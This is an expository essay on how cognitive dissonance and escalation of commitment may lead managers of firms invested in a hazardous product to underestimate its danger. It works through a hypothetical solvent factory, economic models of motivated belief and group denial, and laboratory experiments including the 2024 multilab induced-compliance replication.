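# Cognitive dissonance and escalation of commitment in firms invested in hazardous products

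## The two theories and what they predict about a firm with a dangerous product

Psychologists and management researchers use the concepts of cognitive dissonance and escalation of commitment to explain why people stand by decisions that have turned out badly. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's own conduct. Leon Festinger, an American social psychologist, published the theory in 1957. He proposed that people reduce this discomfort by changing a belief, adding a justification or changing their conduct. Escalation of commitment means putting more resources into a course of action after evidence that it is failing, when withdrawing has better prospects. Barry Staw, a researcher on behaviour in organisations, began to study it in the 1970s and drew on Festinger for his main explanation. Either concept might explain why managers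 at a firm that has invested heavily in a product respond to evidence that it is dangerous by concluding that the danger is small.

A hypothetical firm has spent $300 million on a factory for a household solvent. A year after the factory opens, a university hospital sends the firm a study in which 10 in 100,000 regular users of the solvent die of liver disease each year, compared with 5 in 100,000 other people. The hazard is the solvent's capacity to damage the liver, if it has any, and it doesn't depend on what anyone believes. A risk estimate is someone's judgment of how likely and how large the harm is, so it can change even when the hazard doesn't. If the solvent has a million regular users, a manager who attributes the whole difference to the solvent will estimate 50 extra deaths a year. A colleague who suspects that users also drink more than other people may estimate 20, or none.

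A buyer would pay $60 million for the site and the machines, so $240 million of the original $300 million outlay is a sunk cost, meaning money, time or effort already spent that no later decision can recover. The firm has also signed a contract for a $100 million extension. This brings its capital commitment, which is everything it has spent, contracted to spend or announced that it will spend on long-lived assets, to $400 million, but only the $240 million is sunk. Managers show a sunk-cost effect if that $240 million makes them keener to continue when future costs and benefits are held equal, and a completion effect if they are keener because the extension is nearly finished, whatever it has cost.

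### Festinger's theory

Festinger's theory deals with single pieces of knowledge, opinion or belief about the world, oneself or what one is doing. Two that are relevant to each other are dissonant if, considering only those two, the opposite of one follows from the other. "Follows" here means that a person would expect it, not that it can be proved logically. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, a later account for general readers, Festinger (1962) gives the example of someone who stands in the rain and does not get wet. He adds that people differ in their expectations, so a fact that troubles one person may not trouble another. "I sell this" and "this kills people" are therefore dissonant for a manager who sells the solvent and expects decent people not to sell lethal goods, but a manager without that expectation has no dissonance to reduce.

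The strength of the discomfort depends on how important the conflicting beliefs are, and on how much of what the person knows about the matter points the other way. Festinger put the latter as a weighted proportion:

total dissonance rises with (weight of the dissonant beliefs) ÷ (weight of all the relevant beliefs)

Suppose, for illustration, that the study has a weight of 6 in the manager's mind, and the factory's profits, its jobs and its satisfied customers have a weight of 2 each. The proportion is 6/12, or one half. A consultant's report that criticises the study, with a weight of 3, lowers it to 6/15. If the manager instead decides that the study is a minor matter and gives it a weight of 2, the proportion falls to 2/8. Nobody can measure such weights precisely, and Festinger conceded that a complete list of a person's relevant beliefs was out of reach, so the formula can predict more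 or less discomfort but not an amount.

Festinger's own example was a smoker who learns that smoking is bad for his health. The smoker can change his behaviour by quitting, or change his belief by deciding that smoking does no harm. He can add justifications, for example by avidly reading anything that criticises the research and avoiding anything that praises it. Or he can play down the conflict so that it no longer seems important. Any of these may fail, and the discomfort may last. The solvent manager has the same choices. He can close the line, reject the study, commission the consultant, or tell himself that 50 deaths among a million users is a small number.

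Which of these happens depends, according to the theory, on which belief is easier to change. It is hard to change what one knows about one's own conduct without changing the conduct, and that is difficult when the change is painful, brings a loss or is impossible. A belief about the world is also hard to change when the facts are plain, as with the colour of grass. It is much easier to change when the facts are ambiguous, or when the belief rests on agreement among people and one can find others who agree. The factory manager is in about the worst position, because closing the plant turns $240 million into an admitted loss, the evidence is a single statistical comparison, and everyone else in the boardroom has the same reason to doubt it. The theory therefore predicts that the manager's estimate of the risk will change. But dissonance cannot exceed the resistance of the less resistant belief,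 so as further studies make the deaths harder to dispute, the pressure should at some point shift from the estimate to the conduct.

Festinger's theory also predicts that people look for information fairly evenly before a decision, because they need it, and look for support for their choice afterwards. A firm that received the liver study before it broke ground should therefore weigh it more evenly than if it had received the study a year after the opening.

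A later revision of the theory, the "aversive consequences" version, holds that people feel the discomfort when they have freely brought about an unwanted result that they could have foreseen, and that inconsistency alone does not produce it. The managers who approved the factory could not have foreseen the liver deaths, so the approval should trouble them little, but every month of sales after the study should trouble them and a newly hired manager equally. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones (2007), in *Cognitive dissonance theory after 50 years of development*, review this revision and two others, along with research that challenges each, and favor Festinger's original theory.

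### From dissonance to investment

Staw applied the idea to people who invest. Kelly and Milkman's encyclopedia entry, *Escalation of Commitment*, describes a manager who commits resources and gets disappointing results, which clash with her wish to see herself as competent. She can end the clash by persuading herself that the venture will recover if she puts in more, because a recovery would prove that she was right all along. Staw called this self-justification, which means defending an earlier choice to oneself or others in order to appear competent or decent. It leads to the responsibility effect, in which people who made the first decision reinvest more after bad news than people who inherited it. Staw first reported the effect in 1976, from a business role-play.

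Festinger's smoker changes a belief to fit his conduct, while Staw's investor escalates his conduct in the hope of making a belief come true. Both involve what Kelly and Milkman call confirmation bias, where committed people notice and overweight the evidence for their choice and underweight the rest. This is a form of motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. Schwenk (1985), in *The Manipulation of Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in the Creation of Commitment*, takes from the organisational theorist Gerald Salancik a definition of commitment that includes belief: people become bound by their actions and, through those actions, to beliefs that sustain them. According to TheorizeIt's *Escalation theory*, a second-hand wiki entry, Staw and his co-author Jerry Ross also observed that when facts contradict people's opinions, they look for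 grounds to discredit the source.

Researchers soon proposed other causes of escalation besides self-justification. By 1987 Staw and Ross were sorting the causes into four groups, and most later researchers have kept that scheme.

- Project causes lie in the venture itself. Where most of the cost comes at the start, a small final outlay can bring a large return. An outside event that one can blame for the setback also makes it easier to go on.
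- Psychological causes lie in the decision maker. Self-justification belongs here, and so does loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain and to take risks in order to avoid it.
- Social causes lie in the audience. Kelly and Milkman point out that observers punish inconsistency, so a manager may reinvest to save face even when she knows that it is a mistake.
- Organisational causes lie in the firm. Sleesman, in *When it comes to decisions, breaking up is hard to do*, reports research in which managers reinforced a chief executive's failing strategy because they were afraid to disagree openly.

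Some of the causes on this list are not biases. A project may have option value, meaning that it is worth continuing because later information may show that it is profitable. *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon* (Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, 1988) presents a simulation that produces overinvestment without any decision error. Self-justification usually works through managers' beliefs, but a manager who is saving face may have an accurate view of the project. A firm's failure to de-escalate, that is, to reduce or end its investment in a failing course of action, is therefore weak evidence of what its managers believe.

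### Failing for the investor and harming other people

Escalation researchers began by asking why decision makers hesitate to withdraw from an "economically poor alternative", a phrase from Staw and Ross that *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior* (Bowen and Radzicki, 1991) quotes. Kelly and Milkman's field examples fit that description: bankers who hold on to bad loans, stock analysts who stick to wrong forecasts, and basketball teams that give too much playing time to expensive recruits. In each case the decision makers or their employers bear the loss.

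The solvent factory may be a different case. Suppose it earns $50 million a year after running costs and has ten years left. Leaving interest aside, keeping it open brings in $500 million and selling it brings in $60 million. An owner who counts only money would keep it open whether it had cost $300 million or $3 million to build, so sunk cost plays no part in the decision. Selling is the better financial choice only if the owner expects claims from future users to exceed $440 million, and only then would keeping the plant open be escalation from the firm's point of view. From the users' point of view, withdrawing the product looks better at a much lower level of expected claims. Escalation is defined by which course has the better prospects, but researchers have mostly not had to specify whose prospects count.

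Sleesman does mention a case in which others were harmed. A hospital in England kept up unsafe practices for more than a decade despite patients' complaints, rising death rates and outside investigations. The study he cites attributes this to a culture of optimism, in which staff dwelt on positive feedback and dismissed signs of error. The case makes it plausible that organizations can persist in this way despite evidence of deaths. It is weaker support for a role of past investment, since the study's explanation is the culture rather than money the hospital had spent.

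The threat to the manager's self-image also differs. A losing investment calls her competence into question, and investing more might still prove her right. If the product kills people, she has to defend her decency, and expanding production doesn't help her do that. A safer formula might help, and without one, a lower estimate of the risk would clear her. If Staw's mechanism applies to hazardous products at all, it should probably affect managers' beliefs about the danger more than how much they invest.

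### Selling, denying and believing

Continuing to sell a dangerous product, publicly denying the hazard, and privately believing the denial are distinct, though discussions of dangerous products often conflate them. A firm can sell a product with a warning on the label, an executive can deny a hazard that he knows to be real, and a chemist can sincerely think the product safe but say nothing in public, on a lawyer's advice. The two theories have different implications for selling, denial, and belief.

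| Conduct | Theory | Prediction | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continuing to sell | Dissonance | Managers go on selling where stopping is costly and the evidence is open to argument, and stop where stopping is cheap or the evidence is plain | Neither the cost of stopping nor the clarity of the evidence affects whether they stop |
| | Escalation | With future earnings equal, managers persist more the more they have spent, and those who approved the product persist more than their successors | Past spending and responsibility make no difference once future earnings are equal |
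| Publicly denying the hazard | Dissonance | Managers who have come to doubt the hazard try to win others over; those who deny it against their own belief, with little reason to, come round to the denial | Those with strong reasons to deny change their minds as much as those with weak reasons |
| | Escalation | Managers who have a past choice to defend before a board or the public deny more than managers who have none | Successors with nothing to defend deny just as firmly |
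| Privately believing the denial | Dissonance | Risk estimates fall after the commitment, to below those of outsiders with the same data | Confidential estimates match those of outsiders, or were equally low before the commitment |
| | Escalation | Through self-justification, those who approved the product give lower estimates than their successors; saving face and loss aversion require no change of belief | Those who approved it reinvest more but privately give the same estimates (this tells against self-justification only) |

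Ordinary self-interest is an alternative to both theories, and it best explains the first two kinds of conduct, selling and denial. Profit explains why a firm sells the product. Fear of lawsuits and regulation explains why it denies the danger, and so does the need to keep its backers. In Schwenk's model, executives maintain investors' and employees' confidence in the venture by choosing what to tell them. Psychology can add the most to an explanation of private belief, which is also the hardest of the three to observe.

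According to Festinger's dissonance theory, someone who makes an irrevocable public statement against his own belief will tend to shift the belief towards the statement, but will shift it less the better his reasons were for making the statement. Researchers test this by induced compliance, in which they lead people to argue against their own view and then check whether their attitudes change. People who invoke the theory against executives tend to miss that an executive with a large bonus and a legal department behind him has excellent reasons to deny that the solvent harms anyone, so he should be able to deny it while still knowing better. A junior scientist who agreed to reassure a customer for no extra pay is more likely to come to believe the denial. However, it is unclear how far a salary counts as a reason for one particular statement, and the executive may have other conflicts to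 resolve, such as the one between the deaths and his daily work.

Dissonance theory is also fairly easy to fit to behavior after the fact. A manager who resigns, one who attacks the study and one who shrugs it off all fit the theory, since each has found a way to reduce the discomfort. The table's prediction about selling can test the theory only if someone establishes beforehand how costly it was to stop and how clear the evidence was.

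A low private estimate of the risk also proves little by itself. The colleague who blames the users' drinking may be right. He may also be swayed by wanting next year's bonus, which would be motivated reasoning but not caused by the $240 million. Or the managers who believed the study may have left, so that only the doubters remain and nobody has changed his mind. To show that past commitment lowers risk estimates, a researcher has to compare people who have the same evidence and the same future income at stake but differ in what they have already spent or approved. The researcher also has to find out what they think when they have no one to persuade.

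## Economic models of why people believe a hazard is small

Economists usually assume that people want their beliefs to be accurate, because accurate beliefs lead to better decisions. Seabury et al., writing about workplace safety, describe a standard model in which people understand and use all the information they have about a risk. In that model a manager might deny the liver deaths to a journalist, but he would gain nothing by denying them to himself. Some economists therefore assume that beliefs also matter to people apart from the decisions they lead to, because some beliefs are easier to live with than others. Other economists keep the standard assumption and show that a firm can go on selling a dangerous product even if everyone in charge judges the danger correctly.

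### Choosing a belief to avoid fear

George Akerlof and William Dickens published an early and influential model of the first type in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982). They assume that people care about what they believe as well as what happens to them, that they have some control over their beliefs, and that beliefs last once chosen. A post on Econlib, an economics website, describes the people in the model as fully rational agents who choose to be irrational.

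Their main application is a dangerous job that lasts two periods. In the first, no protective equipment exists. Thinking about accidents frightens the worker, so a lower estimate of the risk makes his days more pleasant. In the second, equipment comes on the market, but the worker still holds the belief he chose earlier, and he buys the equipment only if that belief makes it look worth the price. A low estimate may therefore lead him to go without it and have an accident.

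A simplified example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. The true probability of an accident in the second period is 0.10, an accident costs the worker 1,000, and equipment that prevents it costs 60. In the first period, fear reduces his welfare by f times the probability he believes in. The example leaves out the risk of an accident in that period because his beliefs don't affect it. He will buy the equipment if the probability he believes in times 1,000 is at least 60, so he must believe the probability is at least 0.06.

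He has reason to consider only two beliefs, 0 and 0.06. A belief above 0.06 adds fear without changing what he buys, and a belief between 0 and 0.06 brings fear without leading him to buy the equipment. If he believes 0.06, he buys the equipment and his total cost is 0.06f + 60. If he believes 0, he has no fear and no equipment, and his expected loss is 0.10 × 1,000 = 100. Denial therefore costs less when 0.06f + 60 exceeds 100, which happens when f is above about 667.

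| | Believes 0.10 (the truth) | Believes 0.06 | Believes 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild fear (f = 500) | 50 + 60 = 110 | 30 + 60 = 90 | 0 + 100 = 100 |
| Strong fear (f = 1,000) | 100 + 60 = 160 | 60 + 60 = 120 | 0 + 100 = 100 |

The worker with mild fear underestimates the risk by 40 percent but still buys the equipment, so a biased estimate doesn't prove that anyone behaves less safely. The worker with strong fear doesn't buy the equipment, even though it costs 60 and would have saved him 100.

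The price of protection matters too. If the equipment cost 20, a belief of 0.02 would be enough for him to buy it, and he would choose denial only if f exceeded 4,000. People should therefore deny a hazard more readily when the remedy is expensive, even if it is worth the price. For the solvent firm, the remedy may be to close the factory, which is one of the most expensive remedies possible.

Akerlof and Dickens used the model to argue that a law requiring safety equipment can leave workers better off even though they would not buy it themselves. In the example, the worker with strong fear goes on believing that the job is safe, pays 60 for the equipment, and avoids the accident, so his cost falls from 100 to 60. He will think the law a waste of money, although he would have voted for it before he took the job. An information campaign that made him believe the true figure would raise his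 cost to 160. A regulator who counted only accidents and equipment, and not fear, would find the law and the campaign equally good.

Later theorists have made the role of past choices more explicit. Yang (2025) models a sequence of action, belief and further action, and cites Akerlof and Dickens for the idea that people who enter high-risk industries may grow less sensitive to the dangers and care less about safety rules. Kovach (2015), a thesis on decision making under uncertainty, models people who give too much weight to the possibilities in which their past actions turn out best. A manager at a solvent factory who reasoned this way would favor the theory that drinking caused the users' deaths, because the factory is profitable if that theory is right.

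Akerlof and Dickens's model is hard to apply to such a manager for two reasons. First, the worker in their model has to know that the true probability is 0.10 to work out the consequences of denial, and then has to believe that it is 0. It is hard to see how one person could do both at once. Second, the manager isn't afraid of getting liver disease himself, so his discomfort would have to come from guilt, or from dread of what the deaths will do to the firm and his career. Viscusi and O'Connor (1984) also cite a finding that workers in riskier industries perceive more risk, which is some evidence against widespread complete denial. The finding is still compatible with the milder case, in which everyone lowers their estimate somewhat.

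### How denial spreads among colleagues

Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, models self-deception by separating the moment when people receive news from the moment when they act on it. A person who receives bad news can keep it in mind or push it aside, consciously or not. When he later acts, he has only what he remembers to go on. If he knows that he tends to ignore bad news, he will not fully trust a comfortable memory, so he only partly deceives himself.

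The people in this model belong to a group with a joint project. Each of them either presses on or stops, and the payoff to each member is

payoff = θ × [α × own choice + (1 − α) × average choice of the others]

where a choice counts as 1 for pressing on and 0 for stopping. The number θ (theta) is the value of the project. It is high (θH) after good news, which has probability q, and low (θL) after bad news. The number α (alpha) is the weight of a member's own choice in what happens to him, and pressing on costs him an effort c. Everyone receives the same news, so nobody can learn anything by watching colleagues.

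While they wait for the outcome, members feel hope or dread. Bénabou gives these anticipatory feelings the value s times the payoff that a member expects. If s is zero, the model reduces to the standard one and nobody gains from denial. If s is large, a false hope may be worth a bad decision. Leaving out discounting and any direct cost of suppressing the news, the gain from denying bad news is

gain = s × r × [(θH − θL) + (1 − α) × R × θL] − [c − (1 + s) × α × θL]

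where r is how far the member trusts his comfortable memory and R is the share of his colleagues who face the truth. The first half is the extra hope, and the second half is the price of pressing on by mistake. Colleagues' attitudes enter only through the term (1 − α) × R × θL. When θL is negative, each colleague who faces the truth lowers the gain from denial, and each one who denies it raises the gain. When θL is positive, the effect runs the other way. Denial is therefore contagious if pressing on after bad news hurts one's colleagues.

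Suppose two directors run a venture in which α is 0.5, c is 1, θH is 10, θL is −10, q is 0.9 and s is 0.5. These numbers are again invented. The table gives the result for the first director when bad news arrives.

| | Second director faces the truth | Second director denies it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First director faces the truth | 0 | −7.5 |
| First director denies it | −1 | −7 |

If both directors face the truth, they stop and lose nothing. If one director denies the news while his colleague faces it, he loses 1 through effort and 5 through his own mistake but gains hope worth 5, so he ends up 1 worse off than if he had faced the truth.

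If the second director is in denial, the first loses 5 whatever he does. Knowing this adds dread worth 2.5, for a total of −7.5. If he joins in the denial, he spends 1 on effort and his eventual loss rises to 10, but in the meantime he thinks there is a 90 percent chance that all is well. He expects a payoff of 8, and that hope is worth 4 to him, so his total is −7, slightly better than if he knew. Two boards with the same evidence and temperaments can therefore settle into opposite views, and the one in denial ends up much worse off. This can happen, for some values of s, whenever (1 − q)(θH − θL) is less than (1 − α)(−θL). In this example, the two sides are 2 and 5.

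Worse news can end the denial. If θL falls to −12, the first director gets −9 by facing the truth beside a colleague in denial and −9.1 by joining him in denial, so he faces the truth. Bénabou finds that when members' fates are more closely linked, worse news can instead drive a realistic group into denial. Festinger's theory has no such effect, since it predicts that plainer evidence will eventually push people to change their conduct. Bénabou's model also predicts that attitudes spread down a hierarchy. A worker may lose his job because a manager is too optimistic, while a manager loses little if a worker is too optimistic, so the manager's denial affects the worker's much more than the reverse.

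Contagious denial is more likely in a firm that the hazard could ruin than in one that can profit while its customers die. Bénabou's main examples are firms such as Enron and Lehman Brothers, where people inside the firm suffered heavy losses through layoffs, worthless shares and prosecutions. The deaths of solvent users affect a director's calculation only if he cares about them or expects the firm to pay for them. For a purely selfish board, θL is therefore positive unless the directors expect claims above $440 million, the point at which selling the factory pays better. When θL is positive, a colleague's denial raises the other directors' income and makes them less inclined to deny the danger themselves.

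Bénabou also considers investors who already hold some of an asset when bad news arrives, and finds that the more they hold, the more they gain from denial. Each extra unit raises that gain by s × r times the difference between the unit's price in good conditions and its price in bad ones. He describes this as escalating commitment and a form of the sunk-cost fallacy. But he sets the cost of producing the early units at zero, so the investors deny the news because of the future value they would have to write off, whatever they paid. The model supports the idea that firms with a large stake in a product will tend to deny its dangers, but it contains no sunk-cost effect in the strict sense.

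### Persistence without a false belief

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that people may rationally respond to past spending because it carries information, affects their reputation, or leaves them short of money or time. A firm that has put all its cash into one solvent may be unable to afford a safer one. The information argument also appears in *Mnemonomics* (2011), where an investor with limited memory can take large past spending as a sign that the project once looked good. That inference is weak for the solvent because the directors approved the factory before anyone had studied the solvent's effects on users' livers.

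Option value can justify a delay even when managers think the product is probably dangerous. Suppose a larger study will settle the question in a year, and the managers see only a 30 percent chance that it will find the solvent safe. If it does, the factory is worth $500 million. If it doesn't, they will sell for $60 million, having earned $50 million and run up $150 million in claims in the extra year, for a net loss of $40 million. Waiting is worth 0.3 × 500 − 0.7 × 40 = $122 million, about twice what they would get by selling now. This assumes that a closed factory could not reopen, perhaps because its customers would have gone elsewhere. The managers are right to wait if they count only the firm's money, but if the solvent is lethal, 50 people will die because of the delay. The study's results also remove this reason for waiting, so option value is a less convincing explanation if the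 managers then ask for another year and another study.

Career concerns also give managers a reason to persist. Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut (1989), in *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect*, model a manager who runs his own business and will later look for a job. He chooses between two projects, only one of which suits the conditions. A talented manager is more likely to recognize the conditions before choosing. One who doesn't has to guess, and learns whether he was right only once the project is under way. Employers can't see what he knew or when, but if they see him switch projects, they can infer that he had to guess.

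A manager who switches projects reveals that his first guess was wrong. Suppose that half of all managers are talented, and that talented managers miss the early signs 20 percent of the time and the others 80 percent. If every manager who guessed wrong switched, employers would put the chance that a manager is talented at 20 percent if he switched and 80 percent if he stayed. Employers pay more for talent, so a manager who has guessed wrong weighs the extra income from the better project against the loss in future wages. If the wage loss is large enough, he stays with a project he knows is worse.

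The behavior this model predicts can look like a sunk-cost effect. Kanodia and his co-authors suggest an extension in which learning the truth later is a worse sign of a manager's talent. A manager who learns later has also spent more, so managers with larger sunk costs would persist more, even though the spending itself doesn't influence them. The motive to persist disappears if the news is public, because employers then learn nothing more from the manager's switch. It also weakens when employers are already nearly certain how talented he is. The solvent manager therefore has a career reason to hide an unfavorable test done by the firm's own laboratory, but much less reason to resist a published hospital study.

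The law may let a firm ignore part of the harm its product does. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm can't pay out more than it owns, so it treats any larger liability as if it were equal to its assets. Suppose a firm has assets of $400 million and its product has a 20 percent chance of doing $1 billion of harm. A new formula would remove the risk for $100 million. The expected harm is $200 million, so the new formula is worth its cost to society. But the firm can lose only $400 million, so its expected loss is $80 million and it keeps the old formula, even if everyone there judges the risk correctly. Such a firm also has little reason to insure itself fully, because it would be paying to cover losses that otherwise fall on the victims.

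However, limited liability doesn't rule out denial and may encourage it. Suppose that, in the example of the dangerous job, an employer decides whether to buy the equipment. He feels guilt instead of fear, and he pays only 700 of the 1,000 that an accident costs. If he knew the truth he would still buy the equipment, since it costs 60 and his expected loss without it is 0.10 × 700, or 70. But denial is the better choice for him once f exceeds about 117, compared with 667 for the worker, because a false belief costs him so little. Akerlof (1989), in *The Economics Of Illusion*, makes a similar point about voters, who have almost no influence on the outcome and therefore almost no incentive to use information without bias. A junior manager with little say over the solvent is in much the same position.

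### Observations that would separate the explanations

Continuing to sell the solvent and publicly denying the danger are consistent with all these models. The most useful evidence is what managers privately do with their own money and health. A manager who believes the solvent is safe will use it at home and keep his shares, whereas one who is protecting his career or relying on limited liability will keep it away from his children and, if the law lets him, sell his shares.

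Bénabou cites evidence from finance. Enron's employees had on average 58 percent of their pension portfolios in company stock and could have sold at nearly any time, but most never did. He also cites a study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the housing bubble, and slower to sell, than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. This counts against the idea that the managers knew the market was unsound and were only pretending otherwise. It doesn't establish that their stake in the market changed their beliefs, because people who were already optimistic about housing may have been more likely to take such jobs. Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated reasoning across a whole firm or market.

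A better test would change what people stand to gain while leaving their information alone. In *Priors and Desires*, a theoretical paper, an optimist becomes more confident of good weather if he decides on a picnic, but not if he decides to stay at home, where the weather doesn't matter to him. In the solvent example, the firm could sell the factory and pass all future claims to the buyer. If the managers had chosen a comfortable belief, their private estimates of the danger should then rise towards those of outsiders, unless the old belief persists as Akerlof and Dickens assume. If they had judged the danger correctly all along, only their conduct should change. Experimenters can isolate the effect of incentives on belief much better than anyone studying a firm can.

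Changes in liability are a less decisive test. Under Shavell's analysis, a firm should take more care if courts make it pay for more of the harm. But greater liability also makes false beliefs more expensive, so a manager in denial may begin to accept the truth about the hazard. Since conduct would become safer under both explanations, a researcher would need confidential estimates from before and after the change to tell them apart.

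Missing tests in a company's files are also weak evidence of what its managers believed. In a second version of his model, Bénabou shows that people may prefer not to learn bad news and that this preference can spread through a group. But managers who recognize the hazard may also decide not to test their solvent, because the results could end up in court. If a manager refused a free result that no court or colleague could ever obtain, he would probably be protecting his own beliefs, since he would have no reason to fear disclosure.

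## Laboratory experiments on cognitive dissonance

In a laboratory, an experimenter can give all participants the same information, vary only what they do, and then ask what they believe. Psychologists have tested dissonance theory this way since the 1950s, nearly always on students. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people either argue for something they don't believe or choose between things they like about equally.

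### A dull task and a choice of appliances

Festinger and James Carlsmith published the best-known of these experiments in 1959. They had 71 male students spend an hour on deliberately tedious work, such as loading spools onto a tray and giving square pegs a quarter turn. The experimenter then paid some of them one dollar and others twenty to tell the next participant, a young woman secretly working for him, that the task was enjoyable. A control group told no lie. Afterwards, an interviewer who seemed to have no connection with the experiment asked each man to rate how enjoyable the task had been, from −5 to +5.

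The control group rated the tasks' enjoyability at −0.45 on average, the men paid twenty dollars to call them enjoyable at −0.05, and the men paid one dollar at +1.35. Reinforcement theory, the dominant theory in psychology at the time, implied that the bigger reward should produce the bigger change. Festinger and Carlsmith explained the opposite result by arguing that twenty dollars was a good enough reason to lie and one dollar was not. Each average comes from only 20 men because the experimenters dropped 11 participants, including some who refused the job and some who told the woman the truth.

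Jack Brehm published the other founding experiment in 1956. He asked 225 women to rate household appliances on an eight-point scale and then let each take home one of two. Some women chose between appliances they had rated almost equally, others between one they liked and one they liked much less. When they rated the appliances again, the gap between the chosen and the rejected one had grown by a little under one point after close choices and about a third of a point after easy ones. Women who were given an appliance without choosing it did not raise its rating.

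In these experiments, researchers first induced people to act in a certain way and then measured their opinions, which had moved towards the conduct. People usually assume the reverse, that someone praises or chooses a thing because he already likes it. Opinions moved further when the conduct was harder to justify, as when participants lied for a dollar. But the psychologist Daryl Bem pointed out in the 1960s that discomfort is not needed to explain this, because people may infer their own opinions from their behaviour, much as an onlooker would. A manager at a firm that makes solvents who reasoned this way would conclude that the danger was low without ever having felt uneasy.

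### The statistical objection to Brehm's design

Keith Chen, an economist, and Jane Risen, a psychologist, argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that ratings would spread apart in Brehm's design even if nobody's preferences changed. A rating is an imperfect measure of how much a person likes something, and the person's choice gives more information about that preference.

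Suppose every woman's true liking is 6 for one of two appliances and 4 for the other, and half the women prefer the toaster and half the iron. Each rating is one point too high or too low, with equal probability. The experimenter looks for women who gave both appliances the same rating, which happens only when a woman rates her favorite one point too low and the other one point too high, giving both a 5. These women then choose the appliance they truly prefer, and when they rate both again, their errors average out to zero.

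| | True liking | First rating | Average second rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The appliance she chooses | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| The appliance she rejects | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The gap has grown by two points although no woman's liking has changed. Brehm's comparison groups don't remove the problem. Women who receive one of the two items as a gift get their favorite only half the time, so the average second rating of the gifts is 5 and appears unchanged. For women whose first ratings were 7 and 3, the second ratings drift back to 6 and 4, so an easy choice produces no spreading. Measurement error therefore creates the pattern that Brehm attributed to dissonance.

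Chen and Risen proposed adding a group that rates everything twice before choosing. In the example, this group's ratings would also spread by two points, so only spreading beyond that would be an effect of choosing. When they ran such a group, its ratings did spread, even though its members had not yet chosen. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) instead made the choice blind. They had people pick between two holiday destinations that they believed were hidden on the screen, so the pick could not reveal a preference. Participants liked a destination somewhat better after learning that they had picked it, but not when a computer had picked it. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled some forty experiments that avoid the problem Chen and Risen identified and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations.

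Choosing between things does seem to change how much people like them, but by less than the older experiments suggested. It is unclear how far this finding applies to the solvent, because a manager's belief about the solvent can be proved wrong by liver deaths, unlike a woman's opinion of how much she likes a toaster.

### Thirty-nine laboratories test the freedom to refuse

In the 1960s, researchers on induced compliance mostly stopped varying the payment and began varying how free people felt to refuse. The reasoning was much the same, since a person who could have refused can't blame the experimenter for what he wrote. By 2024, many theorists regarded this freedom as essential to attitude change. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) was based on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, who had students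 write in favor of banning alcohol on campus. The 1983 experiment had ten students in each group and an effect of 2.4 standard deviations, implausibly large for social psychology.

Researchers at 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students for the new test. They told the students that a university committee was considering an unpopular change (a rise in tuition fees at all but two sites) and that their arguments would go to the committee. One group wrote in favor of the change after the experimenter reminded them that they could refuse and had them sign a form saying so. A second group wrote in favor because the experimenter told them to. A third group, also free to refuse, proposed other topics for future committees to consider. Most of the students had given their opinion of the change in a survey at least a week earlier. The main analysis included 3,822 students after exclusions,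 mostly of people who guessed the study's purpose or were leaving the university.

| Group | Felt free to decline (1–9) | Support for the change after writing (1–9) | Rise since the earlier survey | Felt conflicted (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrote in favor, free to refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | 1.00 | 2.61 |
| Wrote in favor, on instruction | 4.44 | 2.66 | 0.97 | 2.66 |
| Wrote on other topics, free to refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | 0.47 | 1.89 |

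Students who could refuse felt freer, but their opinions ended up about the same as those of the instructed students. The difference was −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04, which rules out the modest effect of 0.20 the team had assumed when planning the sample size. Results varied between laboratories no more than chance would explain. Earlier researchers had usually excluded students who refused to write or argued for the wrong side, which favors the theory because people with the firmest opinions are the most likely to resist. Vaidis and colleagues included these students, and being free to refuse still made no difference when the analysis was repeated without them.

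Among students who were free to refuse, those who argued for higher fees supported them more afterwards than those who wrote on other topics, by about half a point, or 0.26 standard deviations. Sleegers, interviewed for the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, took this as some support for the theory's core. The students who argued for higher fees also felt more conflicted, as Festinger would have expected. But among those who were free to refuse, the ones who felt most conflicted were the least favorable afterwards, and the feeling did not account statistically for the change of opinion. This may be because the students reported their feelings after their opinions, and those who had already changed their minds may no longer have felt conflicted. A simpler possibility is that they persuaded themselves, since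 they had spent up to five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees and some of those reasons may have been good.

### The critics and the authors' answer

Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones, whose earlier review favored Festinger's original theory, objected that the instructed students had not felt they lacked a choice. Those students' average rating of how free they felt, 4.44, is near the middle of the scale, so they too may have felt dissonance. Pauer, Linne and Erb reanalyzed the data and found that among students who wrote in favor, those who felt freer changed their attitudes more, whichever group they were in. They suggested that modern consent forms tell everyone that participation is voluntary.

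Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, surveyed earlier work in reply and found nine experiments whose instructed participants had felt even freer, though the researchers had still interpreted the results as evidence for dissonance. The correlation in the reanalysis doesn't show that feeling free caused attitude change, because a student with a strong opinion might both feel less free while writing against it and be harder to persuade. Critics also blamed the pandemic, the length of the essays and a short unrelated task at the start. Sleegers and his co-authors answered the last objection by noting that people are nearly always doing something beforehand, so if a brief distraction abolishes the effect, it will hardly ever occur in ordinary life.

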